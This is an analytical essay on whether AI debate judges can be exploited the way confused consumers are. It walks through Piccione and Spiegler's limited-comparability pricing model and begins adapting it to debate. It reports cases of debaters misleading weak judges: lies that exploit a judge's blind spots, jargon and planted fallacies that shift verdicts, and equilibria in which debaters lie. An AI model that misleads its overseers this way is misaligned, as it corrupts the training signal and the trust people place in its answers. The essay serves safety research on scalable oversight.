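# Can AI Debate Judges Be Exploited Like Consumers? Spiegler's Models of Limited Comparison, Sampling and Foresight

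## AI debate and the economics of choosers who can be misled

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The judge is in roughly the position of a shopper between two salespeople who both want the sale and know more about the goods than the shopper does. The economist Ran Spiegler has built several models, some with Michele Piccione, in which competing sellers deliberately make their offers hard to evaluate, and he reviewed the wider family of such models in *Choice Complexity and Market Competition* (2016). If sellers can profit from confusing buyers, the question for AI debate is whether debaters can also profit from confusing a judge.

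### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by debate. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each debater tries only to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which Kovařík and Carey (2019) write as u₂ = −u₁ in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*.

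Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow one line of objection and reply, which two strong opponents have chosen because the answer depends on it, and does not have to survey every consideration for or against the two places.

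The proposal depends on a claim that its inventors call central and treat as an empirical matter: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would switch strategies after learning what all the others were doing, as Brilliant's *Nash Equilibrium* explains.

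Equilibria matter here because the verdicts are meant as a training signal. A developer runs many debates, rewards the winner of each, and adjusts the AI system so that it wins more often. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this might work for a system that writes large changes to a program. One debater submits the code, and the other reviews it and alleges, for example, that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to which version of a software library is installed, something a person can check without understanding the rest of the code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether, in domains with checkable answers, debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal than the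 bare answer or a single adviser's arguments.

Training also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, because it rewards debaters for steering towards the kinds of argument the judge gets wrong. A judge who errs only on certain kinds of argument therefore does more damage than the frequency of those arguments would suggest.

Irving and colleagues support their hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a problem takes to solve. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob one reply y, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when

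∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another quantifier. With polynomially many rounds, optimal play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total, and also how many fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, then her count for at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice must split it again, Bob points again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge has done some addition and one test.

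Irving and colleagues describe the judges in their theory as "limited but free of error." They worry at some length about people who believe what they already wanted to believe, but their mathematics doesn't model such people.

Their one experiment shows, on a small scale, how an imperfect judge affects the game. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. One program had to defend the true digit and the other a false one, whereas in the original proposal debaters choose their answers freely and may agree. In this assigned-sides debate, judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, is also the honest side's win rate. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels picked by the debaters. With four pixels the figures were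 48.2% and 85.2%.

Debate helped a great deal, but the remaining errors followed a different pattern. With random pixels, they were scattered fairly haphazardly across the digits. In debate, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 particularly easy to pass off as an 8 and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only lit pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. By playing well, the liar had found claims that the honest debater could not rebut.

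### Competition when buyers compare perfectly

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) uses a choice between two vendors as an example of a debate in which each side has a stake in the outcome. In the simplest economic model of such a choice, competition between two sellers is enough to protect the buyer completely. Two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them 10. Buyers compare prices without error and go to the cheaper shop. If one shop charges 15, the other can take every sale by charging 14.99, and the first then does better by undercutting in turn. This stops only when both charge 10. At that point a shop that raised its price would lose all its customers, and a shop that lowered it would sell at a loss, so these prices are a Nash equilibrium. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

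The optimistic case for debate has the same structure. In the holiday example, Irving and colleagues reason that if the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice can win only by opening with the best one, because Bob would counter any worse choice with a better one. Bob's better answer corresponds to the lower price. If the judge ranks answers perfectly, competition removes error from the debaters' answers, just as it removes the markup from the price of a lamp.

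Bertrand's result depends on buyers choosing the best price, and *Failing to Choose the Best Price* (Grubb, 2015) collects evidence that they often do not. One American pharmacy chain sold a hundred Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and a hundred apparently identical tablets under its own brand for $1.99, yet national brands still took 60% of aspirin spending. Pharmacists, who are better informed, bought branded headache remedies 9% of the time, compared with 26% for typical consumers. Sellers can also add to the confusion. Some retailers on a price-comparison site for computer parts advertised a low base price and revealed the shipping fee only at the checkout, where it could make up 98% of the total. Grubb writes that when buyers make such mistakes, markups may persist however many sellers there are.

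This does not carry straight over to debate, because the shops' game is not zero-sum between the shops. If buyers cannot tell which lamp is cheaper, both shops can charge 15 and gain at the buyers' expense. A debate has only one winner, so confusing the judge cannot benefit both debaters, but it can move the win from the debater with the better answer to the one with the worse answer. When sides are assigned, this lowers the judge's accuracy. When debaters choose their own answers, it is less clear that either has a reason to give a false one, because a false answer earns nothing extra. The consumer models therefore need substantive changes before they can be applied to debate, and some of their conclusions may not hold there.

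A mixed strategy means choosing at random among several options with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice loses to an opponent who notices the pattern, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing each option a third of the time. A seller who wants to avoid comparison with a rival may need to be unpredictable for the same reason, and a debater may too.

### Three limits on a chooser

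The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory as someone who has complete information about the options, perfectly foresees the consequences of each, and can solve whatever optimisation problem the choice presents. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for his proposal to replace this chooser with one whose information and computing capacity are realistic. The term now covers many departures from the ideal. Three matter for debate, and they lead to different kinds of exploitation.

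A chooser may be unable to compare two options that are presented differently. If one electricity tariff is a monthly fee and another is a price per unit, a customer who cannot convert between them stays with the current supplier or picks at random. Piccione and Spiegler model how price formats limit comparison in this way. A judge faces the same problem when one debater argues from a statistical analysis and the other from a series of case histories. Each argument may be clear, but the judge has no common measure for comparing them.

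A chooser may also judge a whole by a part of it. *Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler, 2006) models a consumer who faces offers too complicated to grasp and evaluates them by sampling. A debate judge who does the same inspects a few steps of a long argument and assumes the rest are like them. Irving and colleagues imagine a similar case, a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. They note that such a judge is still powerful in theory, since an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. But they suspect that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

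The remaining limit is failing to foresee later consequences. A borrower gives too much weight to a loan's low introductory rate and too little to the rate that replaces it. A judge might accept a harmless-looking definition early in a debate without seeing what it will commit them to ten statements later.

Grubb distinguishes confused buyers, whose errors point in all directions, from buyers with biased expectations about their own future choices, who tend to err in the same direction. Confused buyers see differences between identical products, which gives every seller some power to raise prices. When buyers share a bias, sellers change how the price is structured, with a cheap first year and an expensive second, but the average markup need not rise. Similarly, knowing that a judge makes errors is not enough to predict how debaters will respond to them.

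The distinction between local and surface features applies to all three limits. A local feature is a piece of an argument's content, such as an inferential step or a cited fact. Surface features, such as length, layout and tone, can change while every step stays the same. A judge who checks three of an argument's forty steps is sampling local features and gets some evidence about the argument, though not much. Trusting the longer or more technical-sounding side means relying on surface features, which may provide no evidence.

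Both kinds occur in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 369 people judged AI-written debates about detective stories. The researchers altered some of the debates to favour one side. Professional jargon is a surface change, while a planted logical fallacy is a defect in a particular step. Extra length is hard to classify, because the longer version also included an additional supporting reason. Taken together, the alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The effects of the separate alterations were too uncertain to show whether surface or local changes had more influence.

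### An open question about the judge

Most theoretical work on debate has treated the limits of the participants as limits on computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question, and design their protocol to ask it few questions. They are concerned about an opponent who produces obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to be wrong in which neither debater can say which step fails. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further and gives a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. Its guarantee also relies on black-box judgement. According to the paper, all earlier debate theory shares this assumption, and further progress will have to relax it.

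In August 2025 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the British government's science and technology department, published *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* as part of a funding programme of more than £15 million. One problem it lists is whether formalisations of bounded rationality other than computational limits suggest different equilibria in the debate game. The surrounding text is mostly about predicting how AI systems will behave, so the question is at least partly about boundedly rational debaters. The page also recommends studying cases in which both sides are bounded and the human side much more so. Applying the question to the judge seems a fair reading, and probably the more urgent one, because the institute's alignment team separately counts systematic error by human judges among the major unsolved problems for debate.

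Two papers from the autumn of 2026 come close to this question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. They show that a debater can win with a correct verdict and still use its freedom over what to report to convey information the task did not call for. They study how else a debate can affect a judge who reaches the right answer, so they leave open how often the judge does so.

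Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, does change the judge, who now has selection neglect and adds up the evidence without allowing for a debater having selected it. There are two possible answers, and evidence for the true one weighs slightly more. The debaters announce their answers one after another, and if they all agree, the judge must accept that answer. Each debater mainly wants the judge to select them, and slightly prefers the judge to be wrong.

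With two debaters, both tell the truth. If the first lied, the second would give the true answer, and its slightly stronger evidence would win over enough rounds. With three debaters, the answer backed by two of them wins, because two debaters present more evidence than one. The first lies. If the second then told the truth, the third could join either side and win, and it would choose the false answer because it slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. The second expects this and lies too, as does the third. Sornwanee proves that when the difference in evidence and the debaters' preference are both small, everyone tells the truth if the number of debaters is even and lies if it is odd. The pattern reverses if the true answer is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right.

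No player in this game is limited by computing power. A behavioural limit on the judge and the number of debaters together determine whether the debaters lie, which suggests that the answer to the institute's question can be yes. But the limit in this game, selection neglect, is not one of the three described above. Spiegler models those three with some precision, but for markets, and no published paper appears to have applied his models to AI debate. The following sections therefore derive new debate versions from the published models. Spiegler and the other economists make no claims about AI judges.

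## Price formats that block comparison

*Price Competition Under Limited Comparability* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2012) models a market in which each firm chooses its price and how to state it, and the buyer cannot always compare prices stated in different ways. One of the paper's motivating cases is retail banking. It quotes a European Commission report which found that only 9% of consumers had switched their current account in the previous two years, and attributed this partly to the difficulty of comparing offers. The Commission's remedy was to standardise the information banks give. In the model, a remedy of this kind can lower or raise prices, depending on which formats it changes.

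### The market

Two firms sell an identical product that costs them nothing to make. One buyer wants a single unit and values it at 1. Each firm chooses a price between 0 and 1 and, at the same time, a format from a finite set X. The price is what the buyer pays. The format is only how the firm states that price, such as the currency, the unit of weight, or the period over which a bank quotes an interest rate.

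The buyer starts at one of the two firms, each with probability 1/2. This firm is the default, like the bank where someone already has an account. Suppose the default firm uses format x and the other firm uses format y. With probability π(x, y) the buyer can compare the two offers, and then switches if the other firm is strictly cheaper. Otherwise the buyer stays. The set X and the function π form the comparability structure. Two offers in the same format are always comparable, so π(x, x) = 1. For most of the analysis Piccione and Spiegler also assume that π(x, y) = π(y, x), which seems right for units of measurement, since converting pounds into kilos is as hard as the reverse. One can also read π as the share of buyers who can compare the two formats, so π = 0.3 means three buyers in ten know the conversion.

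Writing π for π(x₁, x₂), the firms' expected profits are as follows.

| | Firm 1 is cheaper | Firm 2 is cheaper | Prices are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of firm 1 | p₁(1 + π)/2 | p₁(1 − π)/2 | p₁/2 |
| Profit of firm 2 | p₂(1 − π)/2 | p₂(1 + π)/2 | p₂/2 |

The cheaper firm keeps its own half of the market and takes a fraction π of its rival's half. Suppose the prices are 0.6 and 0.8. If π is 1/2, the cheaper firm earns 0.45 and the more expensive one earns 0.2. If π is zero, the more expensive firm earns more, 0.4 compared with 0.3. If π is 1 for every pair of formats, the firms are in the same Bertrand competition as the lamp shops, and both set their price equal to cost.

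The buyer in this model sometimes fails to compare two offers but never compares them wrongly. This mild departure from rationality is enough to make the buyer's choices inconsistent. Suppose the buyer can compare format a with b and b with c, but not a with c, and that the offer in a is the cheapest and the offer in c the most expensive. The buyer always takes a over b and b over c, yet takes a over c only half the time. Piccione and Spiegler (2009), in *Framing Competition*, an earlier version of the work, point out that no set of preferences over prices and formats, even randomly varying ones, would produce this pattern. They also note that when π is symmetric, profits would be the same if the buyer had no default offer, saw both offers at once and tossed a coin whenever the comparison failed.

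### Hiding and seeking

A firm that expects to be the dearer one wants the comparison to fail, and a firm that expects to be the cheaper one wants it to succeed. To study this conflict separately from prices, Piccione and Spiegler define a hide-and-seek game, in which a hider and a seeker each pick a format from X. The seeker's payoff is the probability of a comparison, and the hider's payoff is minus that probability. If the hider picks formats with probabilities λₕ and the seeker with probabilities λₛ, the chance of a comparison is

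v(λₕ, λₛ) = Σₓ Σᵧ λₕ(x) λₛ(y) π(x, y).

Since the game is zero-sum and finite, it has a value, v\*. Whatever the other does, the seeker can guarantee a comparison with probability at least v\*, and the hider can keep that probability from exceeding v\*. If firms can quote prices in dollars or pounds and the buyer cannot convert between them, each player does best to choose either currency with equal probability, and v\* is 1/2.

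In most of the equilibria below, firms draw their prices at random, and whether a firm acts as hider or seeker depends on the price it draws. A firm at the top of the price range can only lose from a comparison, so it picks formats as a hider would, while one at the bottom can only gain and picks as a seeker would. A firm in between has some reason to do each.

The value v\* also fixes the max-min profit, which is what a firm can secure whatever its rival does. The worst possible rival gives the product away and chooses formats to make comparison as likely as possible. Against this rival, a firm does best by charging 1 and choosing formats to make comparison as unlikely as possible. Buyers then compare with probability v\*, and the firm keeps those in its half of the market who don't, for a profit of (1 − v\*)/2. Competition cannot push profits below this level, because either firm can always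 secure it with this strategy. Piccione and Spiegler call an outcome "constrained competitive" if profits fall to this level, where firms profit only from buyers' limited ability to compare.

### When prices fall to cost

Profits disappear only under the demanding condition that some format x\* is certain to be comparable with every format, so that π(y, x\*) = 1 for every y in X. Proposition 1 of the paper states that in a symmetric equilibrium, where both firms use the same strategy, both charge zero if and only if this condition holds.

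Suppose such a format, x\*, exists and firms still charge positive prices in equilibrium. If any firms use formats that might not be comparable with a higher-priced rival's, the one with the lowest price among them could gain by switching to x\*. Its offer was already certain to be compared with those of lower-priced rivals, so it loses no customers to them. It is now compared more often with higher-priced rivals, so it gains customers from them. Because the switch is profitable, the original situation was not an equilibrium. Firms therefore end up using only universally comparable formats, and undercutting drives prices down to zero. If no such format exists, a firm can charge 1 and still make some money by picking a format that is not always comparable with its rival's. The competitive result only requires that a low-priced firm be allowed to use the universal format, so there is no need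 to make every firm use it.

Without a universal format, firms randomise in every equilibrium, because no fixed choice of prices and formats is stable. If both charged the same positive price, either could copy the other's format, cut its price slightly and take the whole market. If one were cheaper, it could copy its rival's format and raise its price to just below the rival's. If either charged zero, it would give up the profit it could secure by making its price hard to compare.

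### Formats with nothing in common

The simplest such market has m formats, and the buyer can compare two prices only if they are in the same format. In equilibrium, each firm picks each format with probability 1/m, independently of its price. Whichever format one firm uses, the other matches it with probability 1/m, so v\* = 1/m.

Let F(p) be the probability that a firm charges p or less. A firm charging p meets a dearer rival with probability 1 − F(p) and a cheaper one with probability F(p), so its expected profit is

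(p/2) · [1 + (1 − F(p))/m − F(p)/m].

A firm that randomises over prices must earn the same at all of them, or it would drop the worse ones. At a price of 1 the rival is always cheaper, F equals 1, and the profit is (m − 1)/2m. At the lowest price the rival is always dearer, and setting the profit there equal to (m − 1)/2m gives a lowest price of (m − 1)/(m + 1). Solving for the prices in between gives

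F(p) = 1 − [(m − 1)/2] · (1 − p)/p.

With two formats, each firm earns 1/4, the lowest price is 1/3, and half of all prices are below 1/2. With five formats, each firm earns 0.4 and the lowest price is 2/3. With ten, each firm earns 0.45 and no firm charges less than 0.81. The buyer always buys one unit, so the average price paid equals the two firms' combined profits. With m formats, this average is (m − 1)/m, which approaches the buyer's valuation as m grows.

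These profits exactly equal the max-min profit. The buyer pays a good deal more because of the confusion, but competition removes any profit beyond what a firm could guarantee itself whatever its rival did. Piccione and Spiegler also prove that this market has no other equilibrium, symmetric or not.

The random prices come from an older model, which Varian (1980) built in *A Model of Sales* to explain why shops keep changing their prices. Some buyers know every price and go to the cheapest shop, while the rest choose a shop at random. Each shop would like to charge informed buyers little and uninformed buyers a lot, but it has to charge everyone the same, so it runs sales at unpredictable times. Very high and very low prices are more common than those in between. Because this week's cheap shop may be expensive next week, uninformed buyers can't learn from experience where to go. In Varian's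 worked example with two shops, there are two uninformed buyers for each informed one, buyers will pay at most 1, and the lowest price is 0.5. A market with three incomparable formats produces the same distribution of prices, since one buyer in three compares prices in both markets.

Varian takes the share of uninformed buyers as given. In Piccione and Spiegler's model, the share of buyers who cannot compare prices depends on the formats the firms choose. Varian's two-shop market is the special case in which every pair of formats is equally comparable. The firms' freedom to choose formats matters only in some markets, which Piccione and Spiegler identify in their main theorems.

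### Neutral mixtures of formats

Several of the examples so far have a common property. One firm can mix its formats so that the other firm's choice of format makes no difference to the chance of a comparison. Formally, a comparability structure has weighted regularity if there are probabilities β over the formats, and a number v̄, such that

Σᵧ β(y) π(x, y) = v̄ for every format x in X.

This can hold even when the formats are not interchangeable. Suppose six formats are arranged in a ring, and a buyer can always compare two prices in the same format, can compare prices in neighbouring formats half the time, and can never compare any others. If one firm uses only formats 1, 3 and 5, each with probability 1/3, the buyer can compare the two firms a third of the time whichever format the rival uses. A rival using format 1 is comparable only when the firm also uses format 1, which happens a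 third of the time. A rival using format 2 has a neighbouring format two thirds of the time, and the buyer can make the comparison in half of those cases.

If one player in the hide-and-seek game uses a neutral mixture of this kind, the opponent can neither raise nor lower the chance of a comparison. The mixture is therefore optimal for both hiding and seeking, so v̄ equals v\* and the game has an equilibrium in which both players use it. Conversely, if both players can use the same mixture in equilibrium, every format gives the same chance of a comparison against it, so the mixture is neutral.

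Theorem 1 states that, in any symmetric equilibrium, firms earn only the max-min profit if and only if the comparability structure has weighted regularity. Suppose first that a neutral mixture exists. A firm using it at price p is sure of a market share of at least

½ · [1 + v\*(1 − 2F(p))].

F(p) averages 1/2 over all the prices the firm might draw, so this guaranteed share also averages 1/2. Each firm's average share in a symmetric equilibrium is 1/2 too. A firm therefore can't exceed the guarantee at one price without falling short of it at another, which the guarantee rules out. At a price of 1, the guaranteed share is (1 − v\*)/2, and so is the profit.

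If no neutral mixture exists, the best formats for hiding from comparison differ from the best formats for seeking it. A firm seeks comparison when its price is low and hides when its price is high, so over time its formats are a blend of the two. A rival who charges 1 faces this blend instead of the seeker's best mixture, so it escapes comparison more easily. It earns more than the max-min profit, and because all prices in an equilibrium earn the same profit, so does every firm at every price. The firms don't have to cooperate for this to happen, because each benefits when its rival sometimes charges a high price and hides.

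Theorem 2 shows that the chance of a buyer comparing prices is the same at all price levels if and only if the structure has weighted regularity, and that this chance then equals v\*. Without weighted regularity, prices and formats must therefore be correlated. If a firm used the same mixture of formats at its highest and lowest prices, that mixture would be the best for both hiding and seeking. It would then be neutral, which is possible only with weighted regularity.

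The implication holds in only one direction. Piccione and Spiegler construct a nine-format market with weighted regularity in which firms can still use one group of formats for prices above 2/3 and another for prices below it. Profits stay at the max-min level despite this correlation between format and price. Theorem 1 also weakens when the order of comparison matters, as when a buyer can move from format x to format y more easily than from y to x. A suitably extended version of weighted regularity is then still sufficient for max-min profits, but no longer necessary.

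### Simple and complex formats

Whether a neutral mixture exists can depend on how easily the buyer compares particular formats. One example is a market called the star, which has one core format and four peripheral ones. The buyer can compare any peripheral format to the core with probability q, but can never compare two different peripheral formats. In the paper's illustration, the core is a major currency and the peripheral formats are minor ones. The buyer may know the exchange rates between the major currency and the minor ones, but knows none between the minor ones.

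When q is at most 1/4, the core format is no easier to compare than the others on the whole, and weighted regularity holds. When q = 0, the star is five incomparable formats. When q is above 1/4 but below 1, no neutral mixture exists. The core format then leads to more comparisons than a peripheral one whatever the rival does, so a seeker always picks it, a hider never does, and the value of the hide-and-seek game is q.

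Take q = 1/2, so that v\* is 1/2 and the max-min profit 1/4. In the only symmetric equilibrium there is a cutoff price. Below it firms use the core format, and above it they use one of the four peripheral formats at random. At the cutoff a firm must be indifferent between the two kinds. Let c be the share of core formats, which is also the probability of a price below the cutoff. A firm at the cutoff that uses the core format is always compared with cheaper rivals, who use it too, and is compared half the time with dearer ones. With a peripheral format it is compared with cheaper rivals half the time and with dearer ones a quarter of the time, when the two happen to pick the same format. Counting customers won as gains and customers lost as losses, indifference requires

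−c + (1 − c)/2 = −c/2 + (1 − c)/4,

which gives c = 1/3. Firms therefore use a complex format two thirds of the time.

A firm that charges 1 uses a peripheral format. Its rival uses a core format a third of the time and a peripheral one two thirds of the time, so the buyer compares the two prices with probability (1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/3. This probability would be 1/2 if the rival always sought comparison by using a core format. The firm keeps two thirds of its half of the market and earns 1/3, which is above the max-min profit of 1/4. The cutoff price is 2/3, the lowest price is 2/5, and the average price paid is 2/3.

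Profits shrink steadily as the core format becomes easier to compare with the rest. At q = 0.9 each firm earns about 0.09, and at q = 1 the core format is universal and the price falls to zero, as Proposition 1 implies. So a format that almost everyone can compare with the others achieves most of the reduction in profits that a universal one would.

The star belongs to a family of markets that Piccione and Spiegler solve completely. They divide the formats into two categories, W and Z. Write q\*W for the chance that two formats drawn at random from W are comparable, counting a format as comparable with itself, and q\*Z for the same chance in Z. Let q be the chance of comparing a format in W with one in Z. Weighted regularity holds if and only if

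(q\*W − q)(q\*Z − q) ≥ 0.

If both starred numbers exceed q, formats resemble others in their own category more than those in the other, like two families of units, and firms earn the max-min profit. If q lies between the two numbers, Z contains simple formats and W complex ones. Cheap firms then use the simple formats, expensive firms use the complex ones, and profits exceed the max-min level. A difference in how easy the formats are to compare therefore raises profits above that level. Having many unlike formats does not raise profits above it, though it can be very costly to the buyer, as in the market with ten formats.

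### How simplification can raise prices

Suppose there are two core formats, which the buyer can compare with each other half the time, and the same four peripheral formats. Then q\*Z is 3/4, q is 1/2 and q\*W is 1/4. If a regulator merges the two core formats into one standard format, q\*Z rises to 1 and the other two numbers stay the same, which gives the star with q = 1/2.

This leaves buyers worse off in the new equilibrium because firms change their behavior in response. If firms kept pricing and choosing formats as before, it could only help buyers, who would make comparisons 56% of the time instead of 50%.

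| | Two core formats | One core format |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per firm | 0.3125 | 0.333 |
| Average price paid | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Share of complex formats | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Chance that a firm charging 1 faces a comparison | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a comparison overall | 50% | 44% |

The merger raises prices because it changes which formats mid-priced firms use. Before the merger, a mid-priced firm could use a core format and still escape comparison with some cheaper firms, because they might be using the other core format. After the merger, a core format exposes it to all of them, so it switches to a complex format, and the cutoff price above which firms use complex formats falls from about 0.71 to 0.67. Expensive firms now meet complex formats more often, and comparisons between two complex formats succeed only a quarter of the time, so a firm charging 1 keeps more of its customers. Every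 other price has to earn the same profit in equilibrium, so prices rise across the market. The max-min profit stays at 1/4.

Piccione and Spiegler's 2009 version has an even starker example, with two core formats, each fully comparable with its own two peripheral formats. When the buyer cannot compare the core formats with each other, firms use only those two, each half the time, and each firm earns 1/4. When the buyer learns to compare them, firms spread out over all six formats and each earns 1/3. The better-informed buyer would make fewer mistakes with any given set of offers, but pays an average of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

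Simplification can still lower profits. If weighted regularity holds both before and after a change, better comparability always lowers them. In the markets with simple and complex formats, raising q or q\*W also lowers profits, and only better comparability among the simple formats raises them. If the regulator in the star example merged the four peripheral formats into two, q\*W would rise to 1/2, weighted regularity would hold, and profit per firm would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. The rise in profits from improving the simple formats is uncomfortable for regulators, because those formats are presumably easier to standardise.

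The rate at which customers switch is also not a reliable sign of success. In a symmetric equilibrium, a buyer who makes a comparison finds that the default is the more expensive firm half the time, so buyers switch half as often as they compare. More switching goes with lower profits when weighted regularity holds. But in a star with q = 1/2, cutting the number of peripheral formats from eight to four lowers each firm's profit from 0.357 to 0.333 and also lowers the switching rate from 23.5% to 22.2%.

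### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Piccione and Spiegler take π as given, like a buyer's tastes. They concede that one could derive it from a buyer's earlier decision about whether learning conversion rates was worth the effort. But they argue that people learn such things for use in many markets, so any one market has little effect on what they learn. They leave open whether weighted regularity would emerge if buyers chose what to learn. They also suggest that buyers might leave firms with opaque formats in the long run, which would give firms a reason to be clearer.

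The buyer's rule also leaves out an inference that an attentive person could make. In the star, prices are always above 2/3 in a peripheral format and below 2/3 in the core format. A buyer whose default firm quotes in a minor currency could therefore switch to a firm quoting in the major one without converting either price. Some evidence suggests that people reason roughly this way. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017), in *Choosing not to compete*, report from their earlier work that consumers treat an offer in an unusual format as if it were up to 15% more expensive on average than one they can compare. Buyers who did this would make complex formats less profitable, and could undo the perverse effect of simplification. This objection does not apply to the market with m incomparable formats, because the format there carries no information about the price.

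The model also assumes that a firm can combine any format with any price, an assumption the paper calls "quite strong." This fails if, for example, a product has two parts and the format is the pair of prices for them. The buyer pays the sum, so choosing the format also fixes the price, and the model no longer applies. On this basis, Spiegler distinguishes models in the wider literature where sellers can choose presentation independently of price from those where they confuse buyers by spreading value unevenly across a product's attributes.

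The model also assumes that the buyer never pays more than 1, however confusing the format. The justification is that people who discover they have overpaid can back out, and that a buyer at least knows what the default firm has been charging. This assumption leaves out the worst harm that confusion can do, as *Firm prominence and price framing* (Chioveanu, Gu and Wenzel, 2026) shows in a related market where confused buyers may pay up to some ceiling above their valuation. If the two firms attract equal numbers of confused buyers and the ceiling is twice the valuation, both firms charge the ceiling and give up on everyone else once more than two thirds of buyers are confused.

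The most important assumption is that firms choose price and format together, which Piccione and Spiegler argue fits online selling. They also work out what happens if firms commit to formats first, see each other's choice, and then set prices. Once the formats are fixed, each firm expects to earn ½[1 − π(x₁, x₂)], so both firms choose formats hoping the comparison will fail, and the conflict between hider and seeker disappears. When weighted regularity holds, an equilibrium with the max-min profit still exists, but so do others. With two incomparable currencies, one firm can choose dollars and the other pounds, and both then charge 1 and earn 1/2, twice what they earn when they choose price and format together. In the star with q = 1, simultaneous choice brings the price to zero, but when formats come first, both firms can stick to the peripheral formats and earn 3/8 each, because a universal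 format protects the buyer only if a firm can choose it at the same time as it cuts its price.

In the model by Chioveanu and colleagues, firms also choose formats first, either simple or complex, but one firm is more prominent and gets most of the confused buyers. No buyers are confused if both firms use the simple format, and some are if the formats differ. In the case relevant here, even more are confused if both formats are complex. A rule against jargon can then backfire in a new way. Suppose the prominent firm gets 80% of confused buyers, differing formats confuse 40% of buyers, and two complex formats confuse 95%. By their formulas, the less prominent firm prefers the simple format, because if both formats were complex, it would have almost no buyers left to win over. If a rule against jargon cuts the 95% to 70%, that firm switches to the complex format. The share of confused buyers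 then rises from 40% to 70%, and the average price rises from about 0.56 to 0.85.

*The Equivalence Between Sequential and Simultaneous Firm Decisions* (Mamadehussene and Silva, 2020) offers a partial defence of modelling format and price as simultaneous choices. Committing early to a format, or to any other decision, benefits a firm because it changes the rival's price. But buyers usually consider only a few of the firms in a market. If there are many firms and each buyer looks at two, no firm knows which rival it faces for a given buyer, so one firm's commitment hardly affects what the others charge. In the paper's example, firms first decide whether to stock a product or sell it only to order, and a quarter of buyers need it immediately. With two firms, one sells it only to order, which lets both charge more. With more than six, all of them stock it, as they would if they chose stock and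 price together. The defence fails where two rivals know that they face each other, because it depends on firms being uncertain about which rival they face.

Real sellers may not play the one-shot equilibrium. Crosetto and Gaudeul ran an experiment in which students acted as firms in markets of three, choosing prices and formats for simulated buyers. When participants could see their rivals' choices, they kept their formats different and their prices high, especially in markets where many buyers would have compared offers in a common format. Neither best responses nor imitation of the most successful firm explained this. Crosetto and Gaudeul attribute it to tacit cooperation, sustained because any participant who made comparison easy could expect a price war. When participants could not see their rivals' choices, a large share of buyers who would compare offers in a common format had the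 opposite effect, and profits were the lowest in the experiment.

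## A judge who can compare only some arguments

In Piccione and Spiegler's model, a buyer understands each price but cannot always compare two of them. A debate judge can likewise understand two arguments but be unable to compare them. The debate game below is a new adaptation of the model to such a judge, and Piccione and Spiegler make no claims about it.

### From price formats to styles of argument

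Suppose a town council asks whether its reservoir would last through a two-year drought. One AI debater correctly says that it would not. It calculates the monthly inflow, evaporation and water use, and finds that the reservoir would be empty in month 19. The other debater argues by analogy that the reservoir would last, because a neighbouring town with a reservoir of the same size came through the last two-year drought with a quarter of its water left. A lay judge can follow both arguments but can't tell which is wrong, because no step in one contradicts a step in the other.

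If both debaters had calculated, the judge could have compared the calculations line by line and found where they differ, such as a missing figure for evaporation. If both had used analogies, the judge could have asked which comparison town was more like this one, and might have noticed that the neighbouring town has half as many people. A debater could also argue in other styles, such as by presenting statistics on sixty years of rainfall and reservoir levels or citing a hydrologist's report.

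| In the market | In the debate |
|---|---|
| Price | Hidden error, meaning how far the debater's answer is from the truth |
| Price format | Style of argument |
| Chance π(x, y) that the buyer can compare formats x and y | Chance π(x, y) that the judge can compare arguments in styles x and y |
| Default firm | The judge's prior view, or a coin flip |
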